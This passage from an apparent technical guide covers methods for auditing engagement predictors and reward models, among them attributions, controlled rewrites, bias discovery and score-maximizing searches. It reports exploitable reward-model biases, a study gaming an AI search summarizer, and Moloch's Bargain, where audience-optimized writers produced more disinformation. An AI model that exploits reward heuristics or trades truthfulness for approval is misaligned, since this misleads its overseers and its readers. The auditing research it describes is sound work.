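- **Repeated training.** They trained the same model eight times from different random starting points. For some kinds of text the attention weights varied a good deal between runs, which makes it less surprising that a deliberate search could find different ones.
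- **Reusing the weights.** They gave the attention weights to a much simpler model that looked at each word separately. On diabetes it reached 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights therefore contained real information about which words matter.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while attending to different words. It could do so to a considerable degree without losing accuracy. But when they gave such weights to the simpler model, its score on film reviews fell from 0.905 to 0.700.

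The reply accepted much of the criticism. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the low correlations convincing and confirmed that models with different attention can make the same predictions. They also cautioned anyone looking for the one faithful account of a model's decision. Their main defense was that attention contains useful information and can give plausible explanations. An auditor needs faithful explanations, because a plausible one can be wrong about the model.

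Later work hasn't produced a general answer. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites research that found that attention's usefulness depends heavily on the task, and notes that both sides had argued mostly from experiments. Some researchers now back up attention with another check, and the evidence then comes from that check rather than from the attention weights. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), a model predicts which laws apply to a court case, and the researchers tested its attention by removing the sentences with the highest weights and checking whether the predictions changed.

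The uniform-weights test would have been easy to run on the Reddit models. Weissburg and colleagues did test removing the filter over neighboring words, which lowered accuracy on r/travel from 82.3% to 80.8%. They didn't report a version without attention, so it isn't clear that attention, the part they interpreted, contributed much to accuracy.

### Attention in language models

Most of this dispute concerned models with a single attention layer, but newer evidence from transformers is also discouraging. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the similarity values of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, so that every layer drew on these tokens more. They did this in four language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. Attention to the tokens rose by 16% to 24%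 where they measured it.

If attention showed how much the models depended on these tokens, the change should have affected how well they used the earlier text. It made no significant difference in GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama. In another model, small gains at short distances and losses at longer ones roughly canceled out. A 3-billion-parameter Llama got worse, but in only two runs. Dangal and Shakya checked the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so it may have been smaller at longer distances.

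Changing the text itself did affect GPT-2's later predictions. Inserting commas at likely clause boundaries disturbed them about a quarter as much as inserting random words did. The researchers conclude that such tokens matter because of what the model computes at their positions rather than how much other tokens attend to them. They averaged attention over all heads and layers, so individual heads could still be informative.

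Their measurements also show the effect of an attention sink, the tendency of transformers to put a large share of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever it is. When the measured position fell on the start of the text, average attention in the 1-billion-parameter Llama was more than three times as high as at a distance of five tokens. An auditor who averaged the attention weights of a Llama-based headline model could easily mistake the first word for the most important one.

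*Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who criticized the whole debate by asking why researchers try to make attention faithful when other methods measure importance directly. Those methods are easy to apply to an engagement predictor because it outputs a single score.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient is the slope of the score with respect to one input. The example predictor has the rule score = 0.4N + C(1.3P − 0.3), so its slopes are:

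- number: 0.4
- conflict: 1.3P − 0.3
- politics: 1.3C

Unlike attention weights, these values can be positive or negative. The slope for conflict is 1.0 in political headlines and −0.3 in others, a difference that the average effect of 0.09 did not show. For real text, software calculates a slope for each number in a word's vector and combines the slopes into one value for the word. Some methods use only the size of the slopes, which loses the sign.

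A slope describes a small change, and there is usually no word whose vector is only slightly different from that of "clash". Slopes also don't show what contributed to a particular score. A political headline without a conflict has a slope of 1.0 for conflict, although conflict added nothing to its score. Multiplying each slope by its input solves this, but the products may not add up to the score. For "Senators clash over 3 budget amendments", where all three properties equal 1, the products are 0.4, 1.0 and 1.3. They add up to 2.7 instead of the actual score of 1.4 because the method counts the combination of conflict and politics twice.

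Integrated gradients avoid the double counting. The auditor chooses a baseline, such as a headline with none of the properties, and moves in a straight line from there to the actual headline. The method averages the slope for each input along the way and multiplies the average by the change in that input. Halfway along, all three inputs equal 0.5 and the slope for conflict is 1.3 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.35, which is also its average over the whole path. The attributions are 0.4 for the number, 0.35 for conflict and 0.65 for politics, and they add up to 1.4.

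The scores depend heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is a political headline with no conflict and no number, the method gives 0.4 to the number, 1.0 to conflict and nothing to politics, which also adds up to 1.4. Both sets of scores are correct, but they compare the headline with different alternatives. An editor who is covering the Senate anyway would probably want the second set. A common baseline for language models sets every word vector to zero. This doesn't correspond to any headline, so it is hard to say what alternative the scores are comparing the headline with.

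### Shapley values and the direction of an effect

Shapley values, which auditors usually calculate with a method named SHAP, compare a headline's score with the average score. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. The auditor starts by knowing nothing about the headline, so the expected score is the average over all headlines, which is 0.245 for the example predictor. The auditor then reveals the headline's properties one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected score. These changes can depend on the order, so the method averages each property's change over all possible orders. Three properties have six possible orders, but 15 words have more than a trillion, so software has to use samples or shortcuts.

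A number adds 0.4 whatever else the headline contains, and half of all headlines have one, so numbers contribute 0.2 to the average score. Learning that a headline has a number raises the expected score by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and learning that it doesn't lowers the expected score by 0.2. Conflict and politics take more calculation:

| Headline | Number | Conflict | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, conflict, politics | +0.20 | +0.27 | +0.68 |
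| Number, no conflict, politics | +0.20 | −0.27 | +0.23 |
| Number, conflict, not politics | +0.20 | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| No number, no conflict, not politics | −0.20 | +0.05 | −0.10 |

In each row, the values add up to the difference between that headline's score and 0.245, apart from rounding.

Auditors often average these values over many headlines to get one result per property, which can hide the direction of an effect. Half of the headlines have a value of +0.2 for the number and half have −0.2, so the mean is zero, even though a number always raises the score. Conflict and politics also have means of zero, because the values measure deviations from the average.

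In practice the mean SHAP value is rarely exactly zero, and the sign of the small remainder can be misleading. If 60% of the headlines in an audit sample contained numbers, compared with 50% of those used to calculate the average, the mean would be 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = +0.04. If only 40% contained them, it would be −0.04. The sign would change with the sample even though the effect stayed at 0.4. This is a reason to recheck directions inferred from the sign of a mean SHAP value, such as those in Singh and colleagues' study of furniture brands.

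Comparing headlines that have the property with headlines that don't is safer. For numbers, this gives 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4, which is correct. For conflict, the auditor also has to separate the topics. The difference is about +0.55 among political headlines and about −0.1 among the others. Both signs are right, but the real effects are 1.0 and −0.3. Shapley values assign part of the joint effect of conflict and politics to politics, so they can reveal that a heuristic depends on the topic but still understate its strength.

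A common way to rank properties is by the mean of the absolute values, which is 0.27 for politics, 0.20 for a number and 0.12 for conflict. Conflict scores higher on this measure than it did on average effect, but the measure doesn't show the direction of an effect.

All of this assumes that the properties are independent. If political headlines mentioned conflicts more often than other headlines did, the auditor would have to decide whether learning about one property should change expectations about the other. Chen and colleagues illustrated this choice with body mass index.

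*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes SHAP and LIME as ways of predicting how a complex model behaves near a particular input. LIME does this by fitting a simple model to altered versions of that input. This suggests that any explanation can reasonably be judged by whether it helps someone predict the model's output on similar inputs.

### Testing attributions by removing words

The usual test of an attribution is to remove the words it rates highest. If the predicted engagement changes a lot, those words were important. A companion test keeps only those words and checks whether the prediction stays about the same.

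Both tests use texts that nobody would write. Without "clash", the example headline becomes "Senators over 3 budget amendments". If a real model gave this a lower score, the reason could be the missing conflict or the broken grammar. Shapley values for individual words have the same problem, because they also depend on scores for texts with words missing.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found another flaw in a popular version of these tests, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score. A method that scores every word highly keeps more of the text, so the model's output changes less and the method looks better. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected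 number of words, then compared methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

When Huang and Chan kept the words with high scores, raw attention, plain gradients and integrated gradients all did better than random scores on average. When they removed those words, the results were much less clear. On a dataset of single sentences from film reviews, which are about as short as headlines, removing words at random changed the output of both models more than removing the words chosen by any of these three methods. Even a new method that Huang and Chan designed beat random scores on this dataset in only one of the two models.

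This is a good reason not to trust a colored map of "important words" in a headline without testing it on the model in question, but it doesn't prove that the attributions were wrong. Huang and Chan removed words by setting their vectors to zero, and they acknowledge that the altered input may still differ from natural text. The models they tested were also classifying sentiment through a prompt, not predicting clicks with a trained output layer.

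One of their examples shows that a value for each word can't express the effect of a short phrase. A negative review contained the words "very little positive". Several methods highlighted "positive" or words near it, but the whole phrase makes the review negative.

### Filtering attention results with a second analysis

Attention weights don't show whether a word raises or lowers a prediction, and correlations can be spurious, but combining the two might remove some of the errors. Rajaram and Manchanda (2020), in *Influencer Videos*, tried this on 1,620 videos from 33 YouTube influencers. They trained separate models on the videos' words, sounds and images to predict four outcomes: comments per view, likes and dislikes per view, the ratio of likes to dislikes, and whether the top comments were positive. The text model was BERT, which they trained further on the videos' titles, descriptions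 and transcripts.

They analyzed the text in two steps. They first tested whether the model paid more attention to certain words, such as brand names, than to others, after adjusting for the influencer, the word's position and the length of the text. They then tested whether videos containing those words had higher or lower *predicted* engagement. They kept only the relationships that appeared in both steps. For images they used gradients instead of attention, which showed the direction of each effect on the prediction and took less computing. So that the results wouldn't depend on a single training run, they trained each text and audio model 50 times and each image model 25 times.

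One relationship that passed both steps was between brand mentions and predicted comment sentiment. The text model gave more attention weight to brand names in the first 30 seconds or the middle of a video, and it predicted less positive comments for videos that mentioned them there. Larger images of people in the first 30 seconds went with a higher predicted ratio of likes to dislikes. Rajaram and Manchanda also tested the procedure on simulated data. They don't claim the remaining relationships are causal, and present them as a shortlist for proper experiments.

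The procedure is a clear improvement on a list of high-attention words. The second step supplies the direction, and because that step uses the model's predictions instead of real engagement, the results describe the model, which is what an auditor wants.

The attention step is harder to justify. Rajaram and Manchanda assume that a feature can't affect the prediction unless the model attends to it. But BERT mixes information between words in every layer, so a brand name can influence the prediction through the vectors of neighboring words while its own position gets little attention. The filter could therefore discard real heuristics. It could also keep false ones if brand names get attention for some unrelated reason and tend to appear in videos that the model scores low because of other words.

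The procedure also deliberately removes features that matter only some of the time, which Rajaram and Manchanda call "sporadically important". Conflict fits this description in the example predictor, because its effects on political headlines and on other headlines largely cancel out on average. With a noisier model or a smaller sample, the second step could easily miss conflict, and the filter would drop it.

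Rajaram and Manchanda wanted to learn about viewers. Experiments on viewers are expensive, so a shortlist is useful. But testing the model costs very little. An auditor who suspects that brand names lower the score can remove them from a few hundred transcripts, repair the sentences and run the model again.

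## Changing the text and watching the score

A controlled edit changes one property of a text and keeps the rest as fixed as possible. An auditor might remove the brand names from a transcript and run the model again. The difference between the two scores is the effect of the edit on that text's score. Measuring it requires only black-box access. *Viral Content Classifier*, for example, is a public web page that runs a small language model trained on 100,000 Reddit and Twitter posts. Anyone can paste in a post, change a word and see how the prediction changes.

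The effect on a single text may be a quirk of that text, so an audit averages over many:

1. Choose a property and define it narrowly enough that two people would agree on whether a headline has it.
2. Draw a random sample of the content that the model normally scores.
3. Write two versions of each item, one with the property and one without, and leave everything else alone.
4. Score both versions and subtract.
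5. Average the differences and calculate a 95% interval, which is roughly the average plus or minus two standard errors.
6. Repeat within topics, and within audiences if the model also uses facts about the viewer.

The language model in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) predicts how a particular user will react to an item (like, share, favorite, dislike or comment) from the item's text and a history of 150 earlier steps. The same edit could raise the score for one user and lower it for another, so an auditor of such a model would have to score each pair of texts with many different histories.

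### From software testing to text pairs

Software engineers have long tested programs by checking their outputs for given inputs, without reading the code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied this approach to language models with a tool called CheckList. Some of its tests use simple sentences with a known right answer. Others change the text in a way that shouldn't affect the output, such as replacing one place name with another, or in a way that should push the output in a known direction.

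"Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" reports using this method on sentiment classifiers that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in 2019. Replacing one place name with another in tweets sent to airlines changed the output of Google's classifier in 20.8% of cases. Adding an insult such as "You are lame." made the same classifier rate the tweet noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases. Models for such tasks had looked about as accurate as people on standard benchmarks. The method still applies, though these classifiers are long out of date.

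An auditor testing an engagement predictor has to report how far the score moved instead of counting failures, because nobody knows in advance whether mentioning Cuba should raise a post's predicted clicks. Auditors can count failures in a sentiment model because they know that adding an insult to a tweet shouldn't make its score more positive.

CheckList generates many of its texts from templates. A template for headlines might produce "Senators clash over the farm bill" and "Senators meet over the farm bill", which differ in one word. Deleting "clash" instead of replacing it would leave an ungrammatical sentence. Templates give excellent control over what changes, but the headlines resemble one another, so an effect measured on them may not hold for real headlines.

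The alternative is to rewrite real texts. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work of this kind, including a 2022 benchmark for which people rewrote restaurant reviews by hand, and later studies in which language models did the rewriting. Rewriting with a model has become cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each.

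Most of the recent evidence comes from reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two chatbot responses people will prefer. Developers use these models' scores to train chatbots. Reward models are similar to engagement predictors, and many learn from pairs in the same way. But the people who supply the preferences usually compare answers deliberately rather than scrolling past them, so the methods carry over to engagement predictors better than the findings do.

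### An average can hide opposite effects

A correctly executed test can still mislead. Suppose an auditor of the example predictor takes 400 random headlines and writes two versions of each, one that mentions a conflict and one that doesn't. About 120 of the headlines are about politics, and conflict raises their scores by 1.0. It lowers the scores of the other 280 by 0.3. The mean change is

(120 × 1.0 − 280 × 0.3)/400 = 0.09

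The changes have a standard deviation of 0.60, so the standard error of the mean is 0.60/√400 = 0.03, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.15. The auditor could truthfully report that conflict raises scores slightly, but no headline's score changes by the average of 0.09, or by any other amount in that interval. The interval measures how precisely the auditor knows the average. A larger sample would narrow it, but the auditor would still learn nothing from it about the two groups.

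The standard deviation is more than six times the mean, so conflict can't have about the same effect on every headline. Splitting the headlines by topic gives the two conditional effects, +1.0 in politics and −0.3 elsewhere. An auditor who hasn't thought to split by topic can sort the 400 headlines by how much their scores changed and read the two ends of the list. Here, all the headlines at the top would be political.

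Very small samples are worse, because they can easily give the wrong sign. With two headlines, there is a 49% chance that neither is political, in which case the auditor would conclude that conflict always lowers the score. *reward-lens* (2026) presents a software library for examining reward models. The library's built-in bias tests use one to three pairs of texts per property. When each was tested on two pairs, one reward model appeared to penalize confident wording heavily and another appeared to reward it heavily. The paper treats these results only as indications and calls for larger sets.

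The average also depends on which headlines the auditor edits. Suppose that politics still makes up 30% of all headlines, but writers already use conflict where it works, so that half of the headlines with a conflict are political and only 10% of those without one are. Removing conflict from the headlines that have it would then lower their scores by an average of 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35. Adding it to the headlines that lack it would also lower their scores, with an average change of 0.1 × 1.0 − 0.9 × 0.3 = −0.17. The average over all headlines would still be 0.09. Reber and colleagues define all three quantities and advise choosing the one that fits the question, which is the −0.17 for an editor who wants to know whether to add conflict to more headlines.

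Splitting works well when the auditor knows what to split by. With a list of 20 other yes/no properties, there are 20 ways to split by one, 190 by two and 1,140 by three. Even if conflict had the same effect everywhere, a test at the usual 5% level would flag about 10 of the 190 two-way splits by chance. The groups also shrink quickly. Splitting by ten properties at once produces 1,024 groups, more than the number of headlines.

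Since an auditor can usually run many queries, they can look for splits in one half of a large sample and confirm them in the other. But more queries don't help with a property that nobody has labeled. If the list of 20 properties didn't include politics, no split on a listed property would fully separate the two effects unless that property closely tracked politics.

### Rewriting changes more than the target property

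The hardest part of the procedure is changing only the feature being tested. A language model asked to add conflict to a headline may also correct a typo, tidy the punctuation or make the headline longer. If the new version scores higher, one of those other changes could be the reason.

Ordinary software can cause the same problem. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) describes a test of a reward model for computer code. The test compared correct programs with copies that contained a deliberate error. The tool that made the copies also standardized their layout. In the first version of the test, the correct programs kept their original layout, so layout alone partly indicated which programs had errors.

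Reber and colleagues demonstrated how large the resulting bias can be. They took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. Then they asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that it began with the other kind of letter, and scored the results with a reward model. The first letter shouldn't matter to the score, but typos do, and GPT-4o corrected them without being asked. One review went through these stages:

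| Version | Begins with | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | vowel | many | −7.6 |
| Rewritten once | consonant | none | −5.6 |
| Rewritten twice | vowel | none | −5.6 |

Comparing the first rewrite with the second correctly shows that beginning with a vowel has no effect on the score, because GPT-4o removed the typos from both texts. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes beginning with a vowel appear to lower the score by 2.0 points, but that difference comes from the typos in the original.

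This is the whole idea of RATE, which stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. The auditor never uses the original's score. For a text that had the property to begin with, the estimate is

effect = score(rewritten twice) − score(rewritten once)

For a text that lacked the property, the subtraction is reversed. As Reber and colleagues put typos into more of the words, RATE's estimate stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite and naive estimates became more negative. The naive estimate compares the average scores of texts with and without the property.

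In another test they used a sentiment classifier, whose scores should hardly depend on a review's length, and selected reviews so that length and positive sentiment were increasingly correlated. As the correlation grew, the naive estimate of length's effect changed greatly, the single-rewrite estimate started near zero and drifted downward, and RATE's estimate stayed the same.

### When a second rewrite doesn't help

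Reber and colleagues prove that two assumptions are sufficient for RATE to give the right average. They don't claim that real rewrites always meet these assumptions, and both can fail for headlines.

One assumption is that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction. GPT-4o fixes typos whether it is adding a property or removing it, so the effect of those fixes cancels out, but the effect of length may not. Adding a conflict to a headline usually takes extra words and removing one saves them, so the versions with conflict will be longer after any number of rewrites. The estimate then combines the effect of conflict with the effect of a few extra words. This could matter because the headline model that Jung and An trained favored longer headlines. An auditor can ask for versions of equal length and discard pairs whose lengths differ.

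The other assumption is that the side effects add the same amount to the score whatever else the text contains. Suppose the rewriting model puts a number into every headline it rewrites. In the example predictor, a political headline with neither a conflict nor a number scores 0. It scores 1.4 after a rewrite adds conflict, and 0.4 after a second rewrite removes the conflict. A single rewrite gives an effect of 1.4, while RATE gives 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0, which is correct because the number adds 0.4 with or without conflict.

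Now suppose the rewriting model instead makes every headline sound political. The first rewrite turns a headline about trimming a garden hedge, which scores 0, into one about a political quarrel, which scores 1.0. The second rewrite turns that into a peaceful political headline, which scores 0. RATE gives an effect of 1.0, but the true effect of conflict on a gardening headline is −0.3. The second rewrite can't correct the error, because the engagement model scores conflict differently in political headlines than in gardening ones.

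Some properties also have no sensible opposite. When Reber and colleagues asked for a change of sentiment in a neutral question about folding clothes, the rewrite included clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". Headlines have a similar problem with topic. Nobody can turn a story about a hedge into one about the Senate and keep the rest the same, so an auditor can group headlines by topic but can't really edit the topic. Reber and colleagues judged their rewrites by reading them, and an auditor should also read a random sample before believing any average.

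### What edits have shown about reward models

The best-known heuristic of reward models is scoring long answers higher. Reber and colleagues found that much of the evidence for it may come from the naive method of comparing existing long and short answers. With that method, length seemed to have a large effect on the scores of several leading reward models. With RATE the effect was much smaller. One of these models had been designed partly to correct another's bias toward length, and RATE showed a smaller improvement than the naive method did. The redesigned model may also have started to penalize complex answers.

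In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded answers averaged 477 words and the short ones 171. An older model favored padding so strongly that it often preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one, but it did no better than chance at choosing the short correct answer over the wrong one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers had selected the training data to remove the bias toward length.

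The content of the added text also matters. The reward model in *When Residualization Helps an Audit* penalized a bare comment line in a program but rewarded a docstring, which is a formal description of what a piece of code does. The two can be the same length, so no correction for length could have separated them. Whether a model gives long texts higher scores is therefore too vague a question for an audit, and the answer for one model is a poor guide to another.

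Results for flattery depend even more on how it is defined. Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that the reward model could otherwise answer correctly. The five models then preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, instead used RATE's double rewrites to make the responses themselves more flattering. The four reward models they tested preferred the flattering version about as often as people did. Three general-purpose language models acting as judges preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. An auditor who reported only that a model "rewards flattery" would leave unclear whether it prefers answers that agree with a user's mistake or responses written to flatter.

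Bharadwaj and colleagues edited responses to 100 questions for each of five properties and asked three people to judge each pair. The reward models' rankings differed from the majority judgment in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of cases for vagueness and jargon.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 examples of the reward models' training data. When only one of two responses contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The models' preference may look much stronger than this partly because Bharadwaj and colleagues counted how often the edited version scored higher. When two versions differ in nothing else, even a tiny effect decides which one scores higher. In the example predictor, a number adds 0.4 to the score, so the version with the number always scores higher, but the same would be true if the number added only 0.01. A win rate shows how consistent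 an effect is, but to learn how much the heuristic matters in a ranking, where posts differ in many ways at once, the auditor needs the average change in score.

*BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test set that uses pairs of real chatbot responses instead of rewritten text. In each pair, people preferred the shorter response, although the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length will get these pairs wrong. Because the responses also differ in content, the test can show that a model makes errors where length is misleading, but not that length caused them.

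Fein and colleagues also found a heuristic that a reader would probably miss. They measured how typical each response was of each of ten language models, relative to the others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models, so reward models seem to favor some models' styles over others. They didn't edit the responses in this test, so something else that varies with style may explain the correlations. If engagement predictors have similar biases, comparing a human-written headline with a rewritten one would partly measure the predictor's bias toward the rewriting model's style, which is another reason to compare two rewrites.

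A model may have some of its heuristics before it is trained on the task. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten open reward models and found that they inherit value leanings from the language models they started from. Jung and An's headline model likewise favored question headlines before it had seen any clicks. Training on clicks reversed that preference, but it might leave others in place if the click data contain little evidence for or against them, and an auditor who checked only that data would have no reason to look for them.

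### Having a model propose the properties

All these tests start from a property that somebody suspected. The list of such properties keeps growing. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) catalogs redundant whitespace, which few auditors would have thought of, along with overconfidence, the position of an answer, invented supporting details and others.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to propose candidate biases in plain words and refine them over several rounds. The search recovered known biases and found new ones. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favored responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. Refining candidates appeared to work better than generating many at once and keeping the best.

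The system in *RewardExplainer* (2026) suggests reasons for a reward model's choices, tests them with controlled edits to the texts, and discards those that fail. From 50 pairs of responses, it produced six candidate heuristics that a chatbot could exploit. Reward models trained on data built to counter these heuristics generally did better on tests of bias, which is some evidence that the heuristics were real.

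A good way to check a discovery method is to see whether it finds what is already known. *UNMASK* (2026) passed a version of this check by recovering known biases toward length and formatting without being told to look for them. But in that test it searched a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses, so an auditor would still have to run it on the predictor's own scores and confirm each finding by editing the text. The confirmed properties could become the entries of a surrogate, much as Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) condense reward models into readable rubrics in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*.

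### Searching for the text with the highest score

An auditor can also find unsuspected heuristics by searching for texts that the model scores as high as possible and then studying what they have in common.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) interprets reward models through the single tokens that get the highest and lowest scores. Llama-3 has about 128,000 tokens, so trying all of them is easy. But there are about 10⁶¹ possible headlines of 12 tokens, so any search for whole texts has to be selective.

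The simplest selective search is to generate many candidates and keep the one with the highest score. In the example predictor, 7.5% of random headlines have a number, a conflict and a political topic, and these get the top score of 1.4. The highest-scoring of 50 random headlines will be one of these 98% of the time. An auditor who repeated this search 20 times would see about 20 headlines about political conflict and would almost certainly notice the pattern, even though the average effect of conflict is only 0.09.

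An auditor who searched only for the highest scores would not find out that conflict *lowers* the score of other headlines, because no such headline would score highest. The auditor has to search for the lowest scores as well. The lowest, −0.3, goes to headlines with a conflict, no number and no politics.

*Let AI Entertain You* (2023) describes how Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, uses this kind of search to write email subject lines. A language model drafts several subject lines from a user's post, and a reward model trained on past user interactions picks the one with the highest predicted appeal. The system raised engagement, while language models without the reward model did not reliably write more engaging lines, even with careful prompting. Nextdoor built the system to get more clicks, but comparing the lines its reward model chose with those it rejected would be an easy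 way to start an audit.

A stronger search trains a language model to write high-scoring texts. *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (2026) did this for AI-written search summaries. The researchers had already shown that language models have biases, but found these hard to define precisely. So they trained a second model to rewrite the short description of a web page, and rewarded it when the summarizing model picked that page among the three most relevant. Making the description much longer was one of the easiest ways to earn the reward. Real search engines limit the description's length, so the researchers added a length term to the reward.

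Blocking one trick in this way tends to lead the search to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* treats this as a problem for developers, since correcting a reward model for a single bias redirects a chatbot's training toward the remaining ones. An auditor can use the same effect to find more of the model's heuristics, by recording and penalizing each one the search settles on and then searching again.

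Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, also use the reward model's own scores to guide a search. The search lets them find and repair failures without starting from a list of suspected properties.

### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when language models learn to please an audience with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For the posts, they used 1,024 news articles for training and another 1,024 for evaluation. Two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, wrote the text. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 users, each with a different life story in the prompt.

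In each round, the writer produced two posts about the same article, and every simulated user commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writer on the post that most users chose. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the users' comments. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful. Afterward, GPT-4o checked the posts for disinformation and for encouragement of unsafe behavior.

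| Writer | Training | Wins against untrained writer | Posts with disinformation | Posts encouraging unsafe behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none | | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen | winning posts | 55.4% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen | winning posts and comments | 57.5% | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama | none | | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama | winning posts | 52.8% | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| Llama | winning posts and comments | 52.4% | 5.5% | 1.4% |

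The paper's best-known figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation, which is the result for Qwen with the fuller training. Its disinformation rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's disinformation fell with both kinds of training, even though its posts became more popular.

The result also depends on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated users defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. With this audience, Qwen's disinformation rose by 77.4% with the fuller training and fell by 11.9% with the simpler training, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly on average. Populist language in the election messages, however, rose for both writers and both audiences, for instance from 26.7% to 30.0% of Qwen's messages in the original experiment.

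GPT-4o's labels are also uncertain. El and Zou checked 20 of its disinformation labels by hand and agreed with 18, but one of the ten posts that GPT-4o had not flagged did contain disinformation. Ten posts are too few to estimate a rate. Still, when GPT-4o flags under 5% of posts, the cases it misses could outnumber the ones it catches, even if they are a small share of the unflagged posts.

The 20 simulated users are a kind of engagement predictor, and an auditor can learn what it rewards from the trained writers. One of El and Zou's examples suggests that it rewards exact figures rather than disinformation. An article reported that a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta had killed at least 78 people. The untrained writer gave no figure, one trained writer gave 78, and the other gave 80. A reader who sees only the post can't tell that 80 is wrong, so they can't prefer it for being false.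 The false figures are more plausibly a side effect, because a writer that uses more figures gets more of them wrong.

Controlled edits could distinguish these explanations. An auditor would show the simulated users three versions of the same post, one with no figure, one with the correct figure and one with a wrong figure, and ask them to choose. If the correct and wrong figures did equally well and both beat the vague version, the simulated users would be rewarding precision and failing to notice errors. A search can point to a heuristic, but a trained writer changes many things at once, so controlled edits are needed to establish which change raised the score.

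El and Zou used sales pitches, but not social media posts, to test whether real people share the heuristics. People preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), which is close to its success rate with the simulated customers.

A related experiment modeled the network as well as the readers. PromptLayer's *Can AI Master the Art of Social Media Engagement?* (2024), a summary of work by Coppolillo and colleagues, reports that a language model trained for simulated engagement learned to match the prevailing opinion, writing hostile posts in a network hostile to the topic. The best text for one audience could therefore do badly with another, so a search run on a single audience finds only some of the heuristics.

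### Why extreme texts can be misleading

Training constrains a model's scores only for texts similar to those in its data. Suppose a variant of the example predictor was trained on headlines with at most two numbers each, and learned to add 0.4 for each number. A search would soon produce a headline with twelve numbers and a bonus of 4.8, far above the score of any real headline. The auditor would have found a flaw, but one that has never affected the ranking of an ordinary post.

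Picking the highest-scoring text makes this problem worse, even for less bizarre texts. A score combines a text's real appeal with the model's error, so the highest of many scores tends to belong to a text the model overrates. If appeal and error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, then on average half of the winner's lead over a typical text is error, and searching harder increases both the real appeal and the error.

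An auditor could keep the search closer to ordinary content by searching only among real posts or light rewrites of them. Nextdoor introduced a similar restriction to prevent false claims and marketing language, so its system works from what users have written and doesn't invent new posts. An audit restricted this way may miss flaws that someone outside the company could find and exploit.

How much a strange heuristic matters depends on the purpose of the audit. To explain how a platform ranks its current posts, the auditor should add the property that the heuristic rewards to a random sample of real posts, measure the average change in score, and count how many posts already have the property. Extra spaces might raise scores considerably and still explain almost nothing about the current ranking, because hardly any posts have them. But such posts will stop being rare once people who want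 more views learn that extra spaces help.

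## Looking for concepts inside the model

Controlled edits and searches need only black-box access. With white-box access, an auditor can also read the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes to produce the score. In Llama-3-8B, for example, these include a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token in every layer. An auditor can check these vectors for a concept such as conflict, change them to see whether the concept affects the score, and search them for concepts that nobody thought to test.

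### What a probe can find

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a text has some property. To build one for conflict, an auditor would:

1. Label a few hundred headlines by whether they mention a conflict.
2. Run the predictor on each headline and record the last token's vector at one layer.
3. Train a logistic regression to predict the label from the vector.
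4. Test it on headlines that it has not seen.

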